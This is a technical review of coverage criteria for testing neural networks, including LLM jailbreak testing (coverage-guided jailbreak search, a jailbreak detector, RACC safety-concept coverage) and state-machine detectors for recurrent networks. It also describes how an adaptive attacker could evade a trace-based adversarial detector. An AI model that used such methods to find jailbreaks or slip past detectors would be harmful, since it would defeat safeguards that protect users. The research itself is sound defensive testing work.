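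Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that improving coverage doesn't help improve robustness. Other studies cited by Kim and colleagues, including a 2020 one by Yan and colleagues, also found that higher coverage doesn't always go with a better model.

This result makes sense given how developers improve networks. Programmers fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line and correcting it. A network has no such line, so developers usually retrain it on the failed tests, and the effect depends on what it learns from them. But Dong and colleagues retrained on images from attacks rather than images chosen by a coverage-guided fuzzer, so their experiment is better evidence that coverage fails to predict robustness than that a fuzzer's images make poor training data.

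### Paths, layers and robustness

Researchers have responded to these results by changing what coverage measures. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes neuron path coverage, which represents the network's decision structure for a given input. The idea comes from control flow, the route that a run takes through a program's branches. Two images might activate many of the same neurons but reach their labels by different routes, and neuron coverage doesn't capture this difference. Neuron path coverage was designed for small networks, and finding the paths is too complex for large language models.

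Yuan and colleagues' criterion, called neural coverage or NLC, measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how they vary together. It needs no threshold for deciding when a neuron is active. For a layer with m neurons, the score is

NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j over the test set, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. If two neurons have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1, the score is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 1.75. The scores of all layers add up to the network's total.

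In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than existing coverage criteria at ranking test sets and at guiding image mutation. Kim and colleagues accept the design of the mutation experiment but reject that of the ranking experiment. They also argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If a neuron's activations on two tests are 10 and −10, for example, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

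Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by updating the score only when a test increases it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with activations of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If those with 10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and the other two tests don't count. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling real test sets 20 times. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. A tester could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the tests.

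NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Adding up the layers is also a problem, because activations vary far more in some layers than in others. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case they tested, and they suggest reporting each layer separately.

Summing covariances also discards information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues compare two three-neuron layers in which every variance is 4. In the first, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. NLC gives both layers the same score, but the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the activations spread over, is 56 for the first and 48 for the second. The determinant takes longer to compute, and Kim and colleagues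 acknowledge that using it wouldn't solve the other problems.

Kim and colleagues dispute how the ranking experiment judged the variety of its test sets. Yuan and colleagues added random noise to 100 test images to make 10,000 versions, which they assumed were less varied than the 10,000 original test images. Using CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues compared the average activation patterns of sets made this way with those of the full test set. Sets made from 100 randomly chosen images stayed very close to the full set, while those made from 100 images in a single cluster differed from it nearly 200 times as much. The choice of images therefore matters, but similar averages don't prove equal variety, because a random sample can match the average and still miss rare cases.

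Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on a series of test sets, each containing all the tests in the one before, so that researchers don't have to assume which set is better. Researchers can also plant known faults in networks and count how many each test set exposes, or let different criteria guide the same test generator and compare the results.

RobOT, a testing method from 2021, replaces coverage with a measure related to robustness. A developer who wants a more robust network can use it without relying on the correlation between coverage and robustness, which Dong and colleagues found to be weak.

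### Coverage in language models

Several of these criteria don't scale to language models. DeepGauge's k-multisection and boundary criteria need the range of each neuron's activations over the training data. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hidden states for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes to store. It therefore covers only five criteria, all of which can run without the training data.

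They tested four models with 125 million to 27 billion weights: OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. They measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary prompts, then measured it again after adding 500 paraphrases of those prompts, 500 plainly harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks. In their view, coverage under a good criterion should rise little for paraphrases and a lot for jailbreaks. The table shows the average increase across the four models, measured in the attention layers at the last token of the prompt.

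| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Plain harmful requests added | Jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-10 coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Neuron coverage and top-10 coverage behaved as Zhou and colleagues wanted and gave fairly consistent results across models. NLC separated the groups most sharply on average, but its increase for jailbreaks ranged from 5% on Llama to 109% on OPT. Counting patterns was useless because nearly every prompt produced a new pattern. On OPT and Llama, the 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 patterns, so adding 500 prompts of almost any kind raised the count by up to a third.

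Neuron coverage still rose by 10.7% on average when Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts with jailbreaks and kept the total at 1,500, so a larger test set doesn't fully explain the larger increase for jailbreaks. But the rise may reflect the prompts' unusual form more than their harmful purpose. It also appeared in OPT and Pythia, which have no safety training to bypass, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the odd templates and instructions in jailbreaks may be part of the reason. Testing harmless prompts in equally strange formats would help to separate the two explanations.

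The difference was clearest in the attention layers. On Llama, adding jailbreaks raised neuron coverage there by 15.7 percentage points more than adding paraphrases did. In the MLP layers, which process each token separately, the gap was only 2.2 points. Measuring after the model had begun to answer generally made the gap smaller, so testers can save computation by measuring only up to the end of the prompt.

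Zhou and colleagues then used coverage to decide which tests to run first. They took the average coverage gain from a single paraphrase as a threshold, kept prompts that gained more and discarded the rest. On 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreaks, the rule made the right choice for 85% of prompts on OPT, 91% on Llama and 84% on Pythia. This shows that coverage can be used to remove near-duplicates from a set of attacks, but not that it can identify the prompts most likely to succeed in a varied set of jailbreaks, because the prompts the rule was meant to discard were all harmless paraphrases.

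They also trained a jailbreak detector on the number of active neurons in each attention layer. It averaged 93.6% accuracy across three models and six datasets. But on a set of ordinary factual questions it had not trained on, it wrongly flagged 4.5% as jailbreaks on OPT, 8.6% on Llama and 17.9% on Pythia, a rate that would be far too high for a public service.

A small trial on Llama compared coverage-guided and random search for jailbreaks. GPT-4 started with five jailbreaks and rewrote each one ten times per round. The guided search began the next round from the version that increased coverage the most, while the random search began from one chosen at random. Successful jailbreaks rose from 6 in the first round to 32 in the fifth with guidance, and from 2 to 12 without it.

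This trial is some of the more direct evidence that seeking coverage can help to find security faults, but it was small. Coverage affected the search only after the first round of rewriting, so the guided search's early lead of 6 to 2 was probably due to chance. That lead gave the guided search more successful prompts to build on. Repeating the trial with many sets of starting prompts would show how much of the final gap comes from coverage.

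### RACC: counting safety concepts

Most of a language model's activations have little to do with safety. A test set that mixes recipes, poems and tax questions will activate many different neurons without testing whether the model refuses harmful requests. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage only along directions in the hidden states that it associates with harmful content.

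They first collect about 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and record the model's hidden states in four middle layers. In each layer, principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most. The score of a new prompt x on direction j is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. Each prompt now has 64 numbers per layer in place of thousands of activations. The tester doesn't name the concepts in advance. When Wei and colleagues looked at the prompts that scored highest on some of the directions, they found themes such as deception, workplace harassment, weapons and self-harm.

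Six criteria then measure what a set of test prompts has covered. The first three treat the directions one at a time, and the others look at combinations:

- Safety feature coverage is the share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above 5.
- Top-k feature coverage is the share of directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt.
- Feature intensity coverage divides the range of scores on each direction into ten intervals and measures the share of intervals reached.
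- Semantic cluster coverage sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and measures the share of clusters that are the nearest one for at least one test prompt.
- Pairwise concept coverage is the share of pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 on both.
- Cluster boundary coverage is the share of clusters with at least one test prompt that is nearest to them but more than a distance of 8 from their centre.

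Suppose there are three directions and two test prompts, with scores of (6, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 1). The prompts cover the first two directions, so safety feature coverage is 2/3. Only the second prompt scores above 2.5 on two directions, so the prompts cover one of the three possible pairs and pairwise coverage is 1/3. A prompt that combined weapons with self-harm could raise pairwise coverage even if earlier prompts had covered each theme separately. Neuron coverage missed this kind of combination in the example of the clown's red nose.

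Wei and colleagues tested the criteria on versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion weights. They started with harmful prompts from one of two public collections, SorryBench or ORBench, and added more prompts of various kinds. The table shows the average change in the six RACC criteria and in the five neuron-level criteria that Zhou and colleagues had used.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
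|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless instructions | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC and the neuron criteria differed most clearly on harmless instructions, which hardly changed RACC but raised the neuron criteria more than any other addition did. A tester who relied on the neuron criteria could therefore improve the score most by adding ordinary requests that don't test safety.

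RACC also rose with the range of harms in a test set. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, increasing the number of harm categories from two to ten raised RACC by 52% and the neuron criteria by only 1%. When the calibration prompts came from two categories and the test prompts from different ones, RACC was 25% lower than when the categories matched. RACC therefore measures coverage of the harms that the tester included in the calibration set, and it may rise little when prompts test for a new kind of harm that is missing from that set.

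### How far the RACC results go

The experiments give stronger evidence that RACC can separate harmful requests from harmless ones than that it can recognise successful jailbreaks. On Vicuna with SorryBench, adding jailbreaks raised the average score by 7.63%, almost the same as the 7.62% rise from adding ordinary harmful requests.

To check whether the choice of settings mattered, Wei and colleagues varied the thresholds and numbers of clusters on Vicuna. They state that jailbreaks consistently raised the individual-concept criteria more than ordinary harmful requests did, but their tables mostly show the opposite. Across all six criteria and both collections, ordinary harmful requests produced the larger increase in 29 of 36 fixed settings, jailbreaks did so in four, and the other three were ties.

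Some of the highest-scoring prompts weren't harmful either. The prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a question about how the model protects users' data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs by itself. This can happen because the calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so principal component analysis finds the ways they differ from one another. These may include differences in subject matter, and a legitimate question can have the same subject as a harmful prompt. Schwarz found a related problem in probes, which often reacted to a dangerous topic even when the request was acceptable.

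The calibration set is also small. It has 100 prompts for 32 clusters, or about three per cluster, so a different sample could change the clusters considerably. When Wei and colleagues reduced the set to ten prompts, RACC rose less for jailbreaks than for more harmful requests. With 20 prompts, it rose more for jailbreaks, as it should, and the difference was larger with 100.

Two further experiments tested whether RACC can help a tester choose prompts. In the first, half of the candidates were paraphrases or harmless instructions, and the goal was to select the other half. Halfway through selection, RACC's valid ratio (the share of selected prompts that came from the wanted half) was 70% on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench, compared with 25% and 38% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would give about 50%, so RACC was usefully better than chance and the neuron criteria were worse.

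In the second experiment, 70% of the candidates were failed jailbreaks. After selecting half of the batches, RACC had found an average of 110 successful jailbreaks and covered 37 categories of harm, compared with 89 jailbreaks and 33 categories for the neuron criteria. These gains matter if a developer has to run or review each test by hand. Both experiments selected from existing prompts, so they don't show whether a search guided by RACC would discover new jailbreaks.

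Wei and colleagues tested only one larger model, a version of Vicuna with 13 billion weights, which confirmed the main pattern. RACC also inherits any gaps or labelling errors in the collections of harmful prompts. The experiments measured the quality of test sets, not whether a model that passes a high-coverage set is harder to jailbreak with new attacks.

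## State-machine models of recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes speech or text one step at a time and updates its hidden state after each step. It has no fixed stack of layers whose activations a tester could compare across inputs, so researchers have modelled it as a state machine, a set of states with possible moves between them. Each input takes a path through the machine. A detector can check whether that path is normal for the network's output, and a tester can count how many states and moves a set of tests covers.

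### Why layer-based methods fit poorly

A tester can treat a recurrent network as a stack of layers by unrolling it, which means copying the network once for each step and making each copy a layer. A five-word sentence, for example, gives five layers. The total number of neurons, which is the denominator in neuron coverage, therefore changes with the length of the input.

The layers of an unrolled network also lack the fixed roles they have in an image classifier, where the third layer does the same job for every picture. The third layer of an unrolled network processes "not" in "it was not good" and "film" in "a good film", so its activations on the two inputs aren't comparable. In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) give this as their main reason for abandoning unrolling, and add that very long inputs make the unrolled network too large to handle.

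Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, found that neuron coverage can measure little in a recurrent network. Their language model had two recurrent layers and ten time steps, and they counted each layer's hidden state at each step as one neuron, for a total of only 20. At most four inputs reached 100% coverage with a threshold of 0.5, and a search guided by this measure found no adversarial inputs. Hidden-state values also stay between −1 and 1. This narrow range limits criteria such as DeepGauge's, which divide each neuron's range into many sections or look for activations outside it.

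### From hidden states to a Markov chain

Du and colleagues build their state machine from a trained network in four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the hidden state after every step. The sequence of hidden states for one input is its trace.
2. Use principal component analysis to reduce each hidden state to k numbers.
3. Divide the range of each number, from the lowest to the highest value seen in training, into m equal intervals. This cuts the space into mᵏ cells, and all hidden states in one cell count as the same abstract state.
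4. Count how often the training traces move from each abstract state to each other one, and turn the counts into probabilities.

The probability of moving from state A to state B is

Pr(A → B) = (moves from A to B) / (all moves out of A)

Suppose k is 2, both numbers range from −1 to 1, and m is 4, so that each interval is 0.5 wide. The hidden states (0.3, −0.7) and (0.4, −0.6) both fall in the third interval on the first axis and the first interval on the second, so they share a cell and the model treats them as identical. If the training traces leave this cell 20 times and 15 of those moves lead to one neighbouring cell, that transition has a probability of 0.75.

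The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In the network itself, the exact hidden state and the next piece of input determine the next hidden state. The chain is probabilistic only because it leaves out the input and the hidden state's position within its cell.

Du and colleagues built state-machine models of four networks. Two were versions of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, with hidden states of 4,096 and 2,048 numbers. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, classified MNIST digits and had hidden states of 128 numbers. Both designs help a network retain information over long inputs. For the speech recognisers, the team collected traces from 193,284 recordings. A grid with three dimensions and ten intervals in each has 1,000 cells. The larger recogniser's traces visited 595 of them and made 13,643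 different transitions.

This is a drastic simplification. If an attack moves a hidden state only along the 4,093 directions that the reduction discards, the abstract state at that step doesn't change. But the network still runs on every input, so the model only has to record enough of the trace to separate normal behaviour from unusual behaviour. DeepMemory, a later tool, reuses the method to look for memorized training data.

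### Similarity between two traces

To compare two inputs x and y, Du and colleagues collect the set of abstract states each one visits, Sₓ and Sᵧ, and the set of transitions each one makes, Tₓ and Tᵧ. Each similarity is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set:

state similarity = |Sₓ ∩ Sᵧ| / |Sₓ ∪ Sᵧ|

transition similarity = |Tₓ ∩ Tᵧ| / |Tₓ ∪ Tᵧ|

If one trace runs A → B → C → D and another runs A → B → C → E, they share three of the five distinct states, so their state similarity is 3/5. They also share two of the four distinct transitions, A → B and B → C, so their transition similarity is 2/4.

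Order matters only for the second measure. The traces A → B → C → D and D → C → B → A visit the same states, so their state similarity is 1, but they share no transitions. Neither measure depends on how often a trace visits a state or on the probabilities in the Markov chain.

Du and colleagues measured a state similarity of 0.71 and a transition similarity of 0.64 between recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature". The plotted traces differed clearly in their later parts, where the words differ.

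### State, transition and boundary coverage

The coverage criteria compare a whole set of tests with the training data:

state coverage = (training states that the tests visit) / (all training states)

transition coverage = (training transitions that the tests make) / (all training transitions)

Neither gives credit for behaviour that the training data never produced. A third criterion, n-step boundary coverage, counts cells outside the training region but close to it:

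boundary coverage = (outside cells within n steps that the tests visit) / (all outside cells within n steps)

The number of steps between two cells is the sum of the differences in their positions on each axis. For example, a cell in column 3, row 1 is three steps from one in column 5, row 2.

Suppose the training traces visit states A, B, C and D and make the transitions A → B, B → C, C → D and B → D. Two tests run A → B → C and A → B → E, where E is one of ten cells just outside the training region. State coverage is 3/4 and transition coverage is 2/4. One-step boundary coverage is 1/10, because the tests reach only one of the ten outside cells. Full transition coverage guarantees full state coverage, since every state on a trace is one end of a transition, but the reverse isn't true. Adding tests can never lower any of these scores, though it can lower Yuan and colleagues' NLC.

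Weighted versions of the first two criteria give more credit for states or transitions that were common in training. On the larger speech recogniser, 100 ordinary recordings covered 67.9% of the 595 states but 99.7% of the weighted total, so the remaining third of the states accounted for very little of the network's normal activity. Testers can invert the weights to target rare behaviour.

Du and colleagues then added either 1,100 mildly altered recordings or 1,100 adversarial ones to the original 100. The mild alterations included background noise and changes in speed or volume. Because both additions were the same size, this comparison is fairer than the one in the DeepGauge experiment, which doubled the test set.

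| Grid | Measure | Original recordings | With mild alterations | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions, 10 intervals | States | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3 dimensions, 10 intervals | Transitions | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6 dimensions, 10 intervals | States | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 dimensions, 10 intervals | Transitions | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 6 dimensions, 20 intervals | States | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
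| 6 dimensions, 20 intervals | Transitions | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Mild alterations raised state coverage as much as attacks did on the coarsest grid, but only about half as much on the finest. This difference may not be specific to attacks, because the adversarial recordings made the network transcribe commands that weren't in the originals, and ordinary recordings of those commands might also have led it into new states. In the tests on digit classifiers, Du and colleagues left out the mildly altered images because the networks classified all of them correctly, but those images would have been a useful control for the attacks.

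### A detector that uses reference inputs

A shorter paper on the tool, *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network* by Du, Xie and colleagues, explains the detector with an altered picture of a panda that the network labels "gorilla". The picture still looks different from a real gorilla, so its trace should differ from the traces of real gorillas. The detector therefore works as follows:

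1. Run the input and note the network's output.
2. Obtain reference inputs that should normally produce that output.
3. Compute the similarity between the input's trace and each reference trace, and take the average.
4. Classify the input as adversarial if the average is too low.

For digits, the references are 50 training images with the same label as the network's output. Speech has no fixed set of labels, so the detector uses a text-to-speech program to turn the transcript into clear speech, which serves as the reference. If an attacker has altered a recording of a weather report so that the recogniser transcribes it as "open the door", the detector compares the recording with a synthetic voice saying "open the door".

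A linear classifier trained on clean and adversarial inputs makes the final decision. Its only input is a single number, so training mainly sets a threshold and should have little effect on the AUROC.

Du and colleagues attacked the digit networks with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, using 9,000 clean and 9,000 adversarial images per attack. (The shorter paper gives 5,000 of each.) They attacked the larger speech recogniser with an audio version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They made 11 altered versions of each of 100 recordings, one for each target command, which took about 12 days on four graphics processors. They trained the detector on eight of the commands and tested it on the other three.

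The abstract of *DeepStellar* reports 97% accuracy in detecting adversarial samples, and the introduction states that the method detects 89% of them for speech and 97% for images. The results table shows that these figures are AUROC values. The best value for speech was 0.89, and the best values on the LSTM digit network were 0.97 for FGSM and 0.93 for both BIM and DeepFool.

### How fine the grid should be

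Each of those figures is the best of 26 combinations, from 13 grids and two similarity measures. The choice made an enormous difference:

| Dimensions, intervals | States, speech | AUROC, speech (states / transitions) | States, digits | AUROC, digits with FGSM (states / transitions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 26 | 0.50 / 0.68 | 28 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| 3, 5 | 107 | 0.69 / 0.85 | 109 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
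| 3, 10 | 595 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 632 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| 3, 20 | 3,811 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 3,806 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 3, 80 | 183,724 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 78,259 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| 6, 40 | 15,804,002 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 194,765 | 0.86 / 0.92 |

A coarse grid puts very different hidden states in the same cell, so normal and adversarial traces look alike. With a very fine grid, two harmless recordings of the same sentence may never share a cell, and if nearly every similarity is zero, the detector does no better than chance. This probably explains the speech results of exactly 0.50.

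As the grid gets finer, transition similarity stops working sooner, because two traces share a transition only if they match in two successive cells. Much finer grids still worked for the digit networks, possibly because their references were real images from the same collection, whereas the speech references were synthetic voices, which differ from human speakers in almost everything except the words.

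A grid that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another. Du and colleagues also compared mildly altered recordings with the originals and measured how closely the similarity of their traces followed the similarity of their transcripts. For the larger recogniser, the grid with six dimensions and ten intervals gave the strongest rank correlation, −0.54 between state similarity and the number of changed words. When used to detect attacks, the same grid reached an AUROC of only 0.76 with state similarity and 0.50 with transition similarity. An operator would therefore need examples of attacks to choose a grid for detection.

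### Limits of the detection test

None of the attacks was adaptive, since they all aimed only to fool the network. To evade this detector, an attacker would need an input that produces the wrong output and follows a normal trace for that output. The similarity score gives no useful gradient, since it changes only when a hidden state crosses into another cell. But the distance between the input's hidden states and those of a reference input does have a gradient, so the attacker could reduce that distance instead.

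The clean inputs were unaltered, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would also flag a noisy recording or a badly scanned digit. The image results come only from MNIST, which Carlini and Wagner had warned against relying on.

Differences in length may have contributed to the result of the speech test. Every successful attack produced one of a few fixed commands, whatever the original recording contained. If the original sentence was much longer than the command, its trace would probably visit more states than the reference trace, and this alone would lower the similarity. A fairer test would use false transcripts about as long as the true ones.

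### Test generation guided by states or transitions

For testing, Du and colleagues used their criteria in the usual fuzzing loop. They started from 100 correctly classified digits and rotated, shifted, scaled or brightened them, or added noise. They kept these changes small and counted any change in the predicted label as an error.

They compared state guidance and transition guidance with random testing and with DeepTest, a tool that applies neuron coverage to the unrolled network. Each method ran for six hours, and the figures are averages of five runs.

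| Network | Strategy | State coverage | Transition coverage | Misclassified images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | State guidance | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| LSTM | Transition guidance | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| LSTM | Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |
| GRU | State guidance | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| GRU | Transition guidance | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
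| GRU | Random | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| GRU | DeepTest | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

State guidance found nearly 40 times as many misclassified images as random testing on the LSTM network, but only about 3.5 times as many on the GRU network. Each guided strategy beat both baselines on both networks, which supports coverage guidance more strongly than the DeepXplore experiment did.

The table gives less support to the idea that tests with higher coverage find more errors. Transition guidance covered at least as much as state guidance but found only about half as many errors. Random testing covered more of the training transitions than state guidance did but found far fewer errors. How a search uses coverage may therefore matter more than the final coverage score. For example, a search for new transitions keeps many images that only visit familiar states in a different order, and then spends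 time altering them.

The 87,596 images came from 100 seeds, an average of 876 per seed, so many of them probably exposed the same weakness. Limits on the alterations, rather than a human check, kept the digits recognisable.

### DeepCruiser, the earlier version

DeepStellar grew out of DeepCruiser, which Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) described in *Deep Cruiser*. That tool only generated tests and had no detector. It used a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the current input as well as the current state:

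Pr(A → B, given x) = (moves from A to B on input x) / (all moves out of A on input x)

The decision process also groups the inputs, using the same kind of grid. Suppose half of the moves out of state A lead to B and half to C, and that B always follows a quiet sound and C a loud one. A Markov chain gives each move a probability of 0.5. The decision process takes the sound into account, so after a quiet sound it gives B a probability of 1 and C a probability of 0. Grouping the inputs also allowed another criterion, input space coverage, which measures how many of the kinds of input seen in each state during training also occur in that state during testing.

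DeepCruiser altered recordings in eight ways, including adding noise, raising or lowering the pitch, and filtering out high or low frequencies. To keep the speech recognisable, it changed volume, speed and clarity at most once each. A test failed if the word error rate exceeded a threshold. This rate is the number of words the recogniser gets wrong divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so transcribing "turn the lights off" as "turn the lights of" gives a rate of 25%.

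In a 12-hour run starting from 100 recordings, state coverage rose from 26.1% to 43.2% on a grid with ten intervals per axis, and from 5.5% to 28.4% on a grid with 100 intervals per axis. The paper reports these as relative increases of 65.5% and 416.4%, but the gains were 17.1 and 22.9 percentage points. The generated recordings had a higher average word error rate on the finer grids.

Altered recordings whose traces were less similar to those of the originals tended to have more transcription errors, and Du and colleagues concluded that seeking new states should reveal more faults. However, stronger alterations could cause both the lower similarity and the additional errors. The experiment also lacked a comparison with random search, which the later test on digits included.

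### Marble: storing robustness in the model

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a Markov decision process to estimate how easily a small change to the input would alter the network's output. It defines a word's robustness as the probability that the output stays the same when a random substitute replaces it. In one example, a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the word "that" in "i really like that movie" may become "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability. The output stays positive for two of the three, so the robustness is 2/3.

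Measuring robustness for every word of every new input would require many runs. Marble instead measures robustness on the training data in advance, groups similar hidden states and inputs, and stores an average for each group. For a new input, it looks up the groups that the trace passes through. This relies on similar contexts having similar robustness. For example, "I love this" and "I love that" leave the network in nearly the same state, so a change to the following word should have a similar effect.

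Marble also replaces the fixed grid with one that it refines repeatedly, and only where its estimates are poor. If the stored value for a group differs from a direct measurement by more than a set amount, the method splits the state that the transition starts from, rebuilds the model and checks again. The resulting models were accurate and at most half the size of those from random splitting.

Du and colleagues tested Marble on six networks that classified news titles, detected abusive comments or judged sentiment. Marble needed an average of 0.03 seconds per input, while POPQORN, a method that calculates how much change a recurrent network can tolerate, took 52.8 minutes. Attacks succeeded more often on the inputs Marble rated least robust than on those POPQORN rated least robust, and less often on Marble's most robust inputs than on POPQORN's. Marble's faster result is only an estimate,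 whereas POPQORN calculates a bound. But POPQORN assumes that inputs can change continuously, which suits audio better than text.

An operator could use a low robustness score as a warning and switch to a backup system. Unlike trace similarity, the score can be low for a benign input that lies near a decision boundary.

### Weighted automata

Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, describe a separate line of research that extracts an automaton, a state machine that reads symbols and can run without the network. Weiss and colleagues extracted deterministic automata, in which each state and input symbol lead to exactly one next state. Okudono and colleagues and Ayache and colleagues extracted weighted automata, which give each sequence a number:

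weight(x₁ … xₙ) = α · A(x₁) · A(x₂) · … · A(xₙ) · β

Here α lists the starting weights of the states, A(x) is a table of how the symbol x moves weight between them, and β converts the final weights into one number. For example, a toy sentiment automaton could have two states, "plain" and "negated", with α = (1, 0) and β = (1, −1). The table for "not" swaps the two weights, and the table for "good" leaves them unchanged. The final weights are then (1, 0) for "good", which gives a result of 1, and (0, 1) for "not good", which gives −1.

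The separate table for each symbol lets the automaton predict outputs, which a plain Markov chain can't do. The automaton must also imitate the network faithfully, and Golshanrad and Faghih cite an argument that automata may fail to do this for LSTM networks. One difficulty is that an LSTM network can learn to count opening brackets, while a deterministic automaton with ten states can't distinguish eleven depths of nesting. DeepStellar avoids the problem by running the network itself and using the state machine only to describe the trace.

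### Clusters in place of a grid

Golshanrad and Faghih group the hidden states with k-means clustering instead of a regular grid. A grid's cells don't depend on where the hidden states lie, so they can split a dense group, and most of them can be empty. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest one and moves the centres until the groups are compact. Each group is an abstract state, and a hidden state that lies too far outside the outermost groups becomes a new state.

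To compare models, they introduced a measure called purity. It looks at the abstract state in which each training trace ends and asks whether traces with the same ending also received the same label:

purity = (traces with the most common label of their final state) / (all traces)

Suppose eight traces labelled 3 and two labelled 8 end in one state, and ten traces labelled 1 end in another. Eighteen of the 20 traces have the most common label in their final state, so purity is 90%. Purity would reach 100% if every trace had its own final state, so Golshanrad and Faghih chose settings using a score that multiplies purity to the power of ten by the average number of traces per final state.

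They then trained a decision tree to predict the network's mistakes from features of the trace. The table compares clusters with a DeepStellar grid. Each pair of figures gives the number of states and the purity.

| Network and task | Grid | Clusters | Error-prediction AUROC, grid | Error-prediction AUROC, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 655, 76% | 25, 93% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Simple recurrent, digits | 21, 49% | 100, 94% | 0.79 | 0.87 |
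| GRU, digits | 7, 19% | 25, 97% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| LSTM, spoken commands | 187,660, 99% | 25, 93% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| GRU, spoken commands | 14, 36% | 15, 98% | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Clusters predicted errors better than grids in every case, using at most 100 states. But the grids may not have been a strong baseline. The grid for the GRU digit network had only seven states to separate ten digits. Even the coarsest grid in *DeepStellar* had 28 states on a similar network. Golshanrad and Faghih also tried a grid based on the directions that best separated the predicted labels, instead of the directions of greatest variation. This raised purity on the GRU digit network from 19% to 78%, so the choice of directions accounts for part of the difference between grids and clusters.

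The decision tree relied mostly on where a trace ended. The most important feature, with 78% of the total importance, was the share of training traces ending in the same state that also had the input's label. If 95 of 100 such traces were labelled 3 and five were labelled 8, a new input labelled 8 would have a share of only 5% and look suspicious. The number of such traces contributed 13%, new transitions contributed 5%, and the two features based on transition probabilities together contributed less than 3%.

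This result raises doubts about how much the Markov chain's probabilities add to the abstract states. One reason may be that the tree used the probability of a whole trace, which is the product of its transition probabilities. A single new transition makes this product zero, and 28 transitions with a probability of 0.9 each reduce it to about 0.05. The mistakes also came from generated test inputs, not adversarial attacks, and attacks might leave more evidence in the trace.

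Golshanrad and Faghih also tested the coverage criteria. For each criterion, they made 1,000 test sets and compared the network's accuracy on the tests that reached the criterion's target region with its accuracy on all tests. For transition coverage, the difference was statistically significant in all ten combinations of network, dataset and state machine. For state coverage, it was significant in all four combinations for spoken commands but in only one of six for digits. In the *DeepStellar* experiment, by contrast, state guidance found the most errors on digits.

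Both results can be true, because a statistically significant difference can be small, and the network may be more accurate in the target region. The test shows that a region is linked to accuracy, but it doesn't show that searching for new states or transitions will find faults.

### Simpler state coverage

*RNN-Test* uses no traces from the training data. Its hidden-state coverage is the fraction of entries in the hidden-state vectors that have been the largest in their vector on at least one test. If two tests produce the vectors (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) at the same step, they cover two of the three entries, so coverage is 2/3. For LSTM networks, a second criterion divides the values of the cell state, an additional memory vector, into five ranges and measures how many values fall in each.

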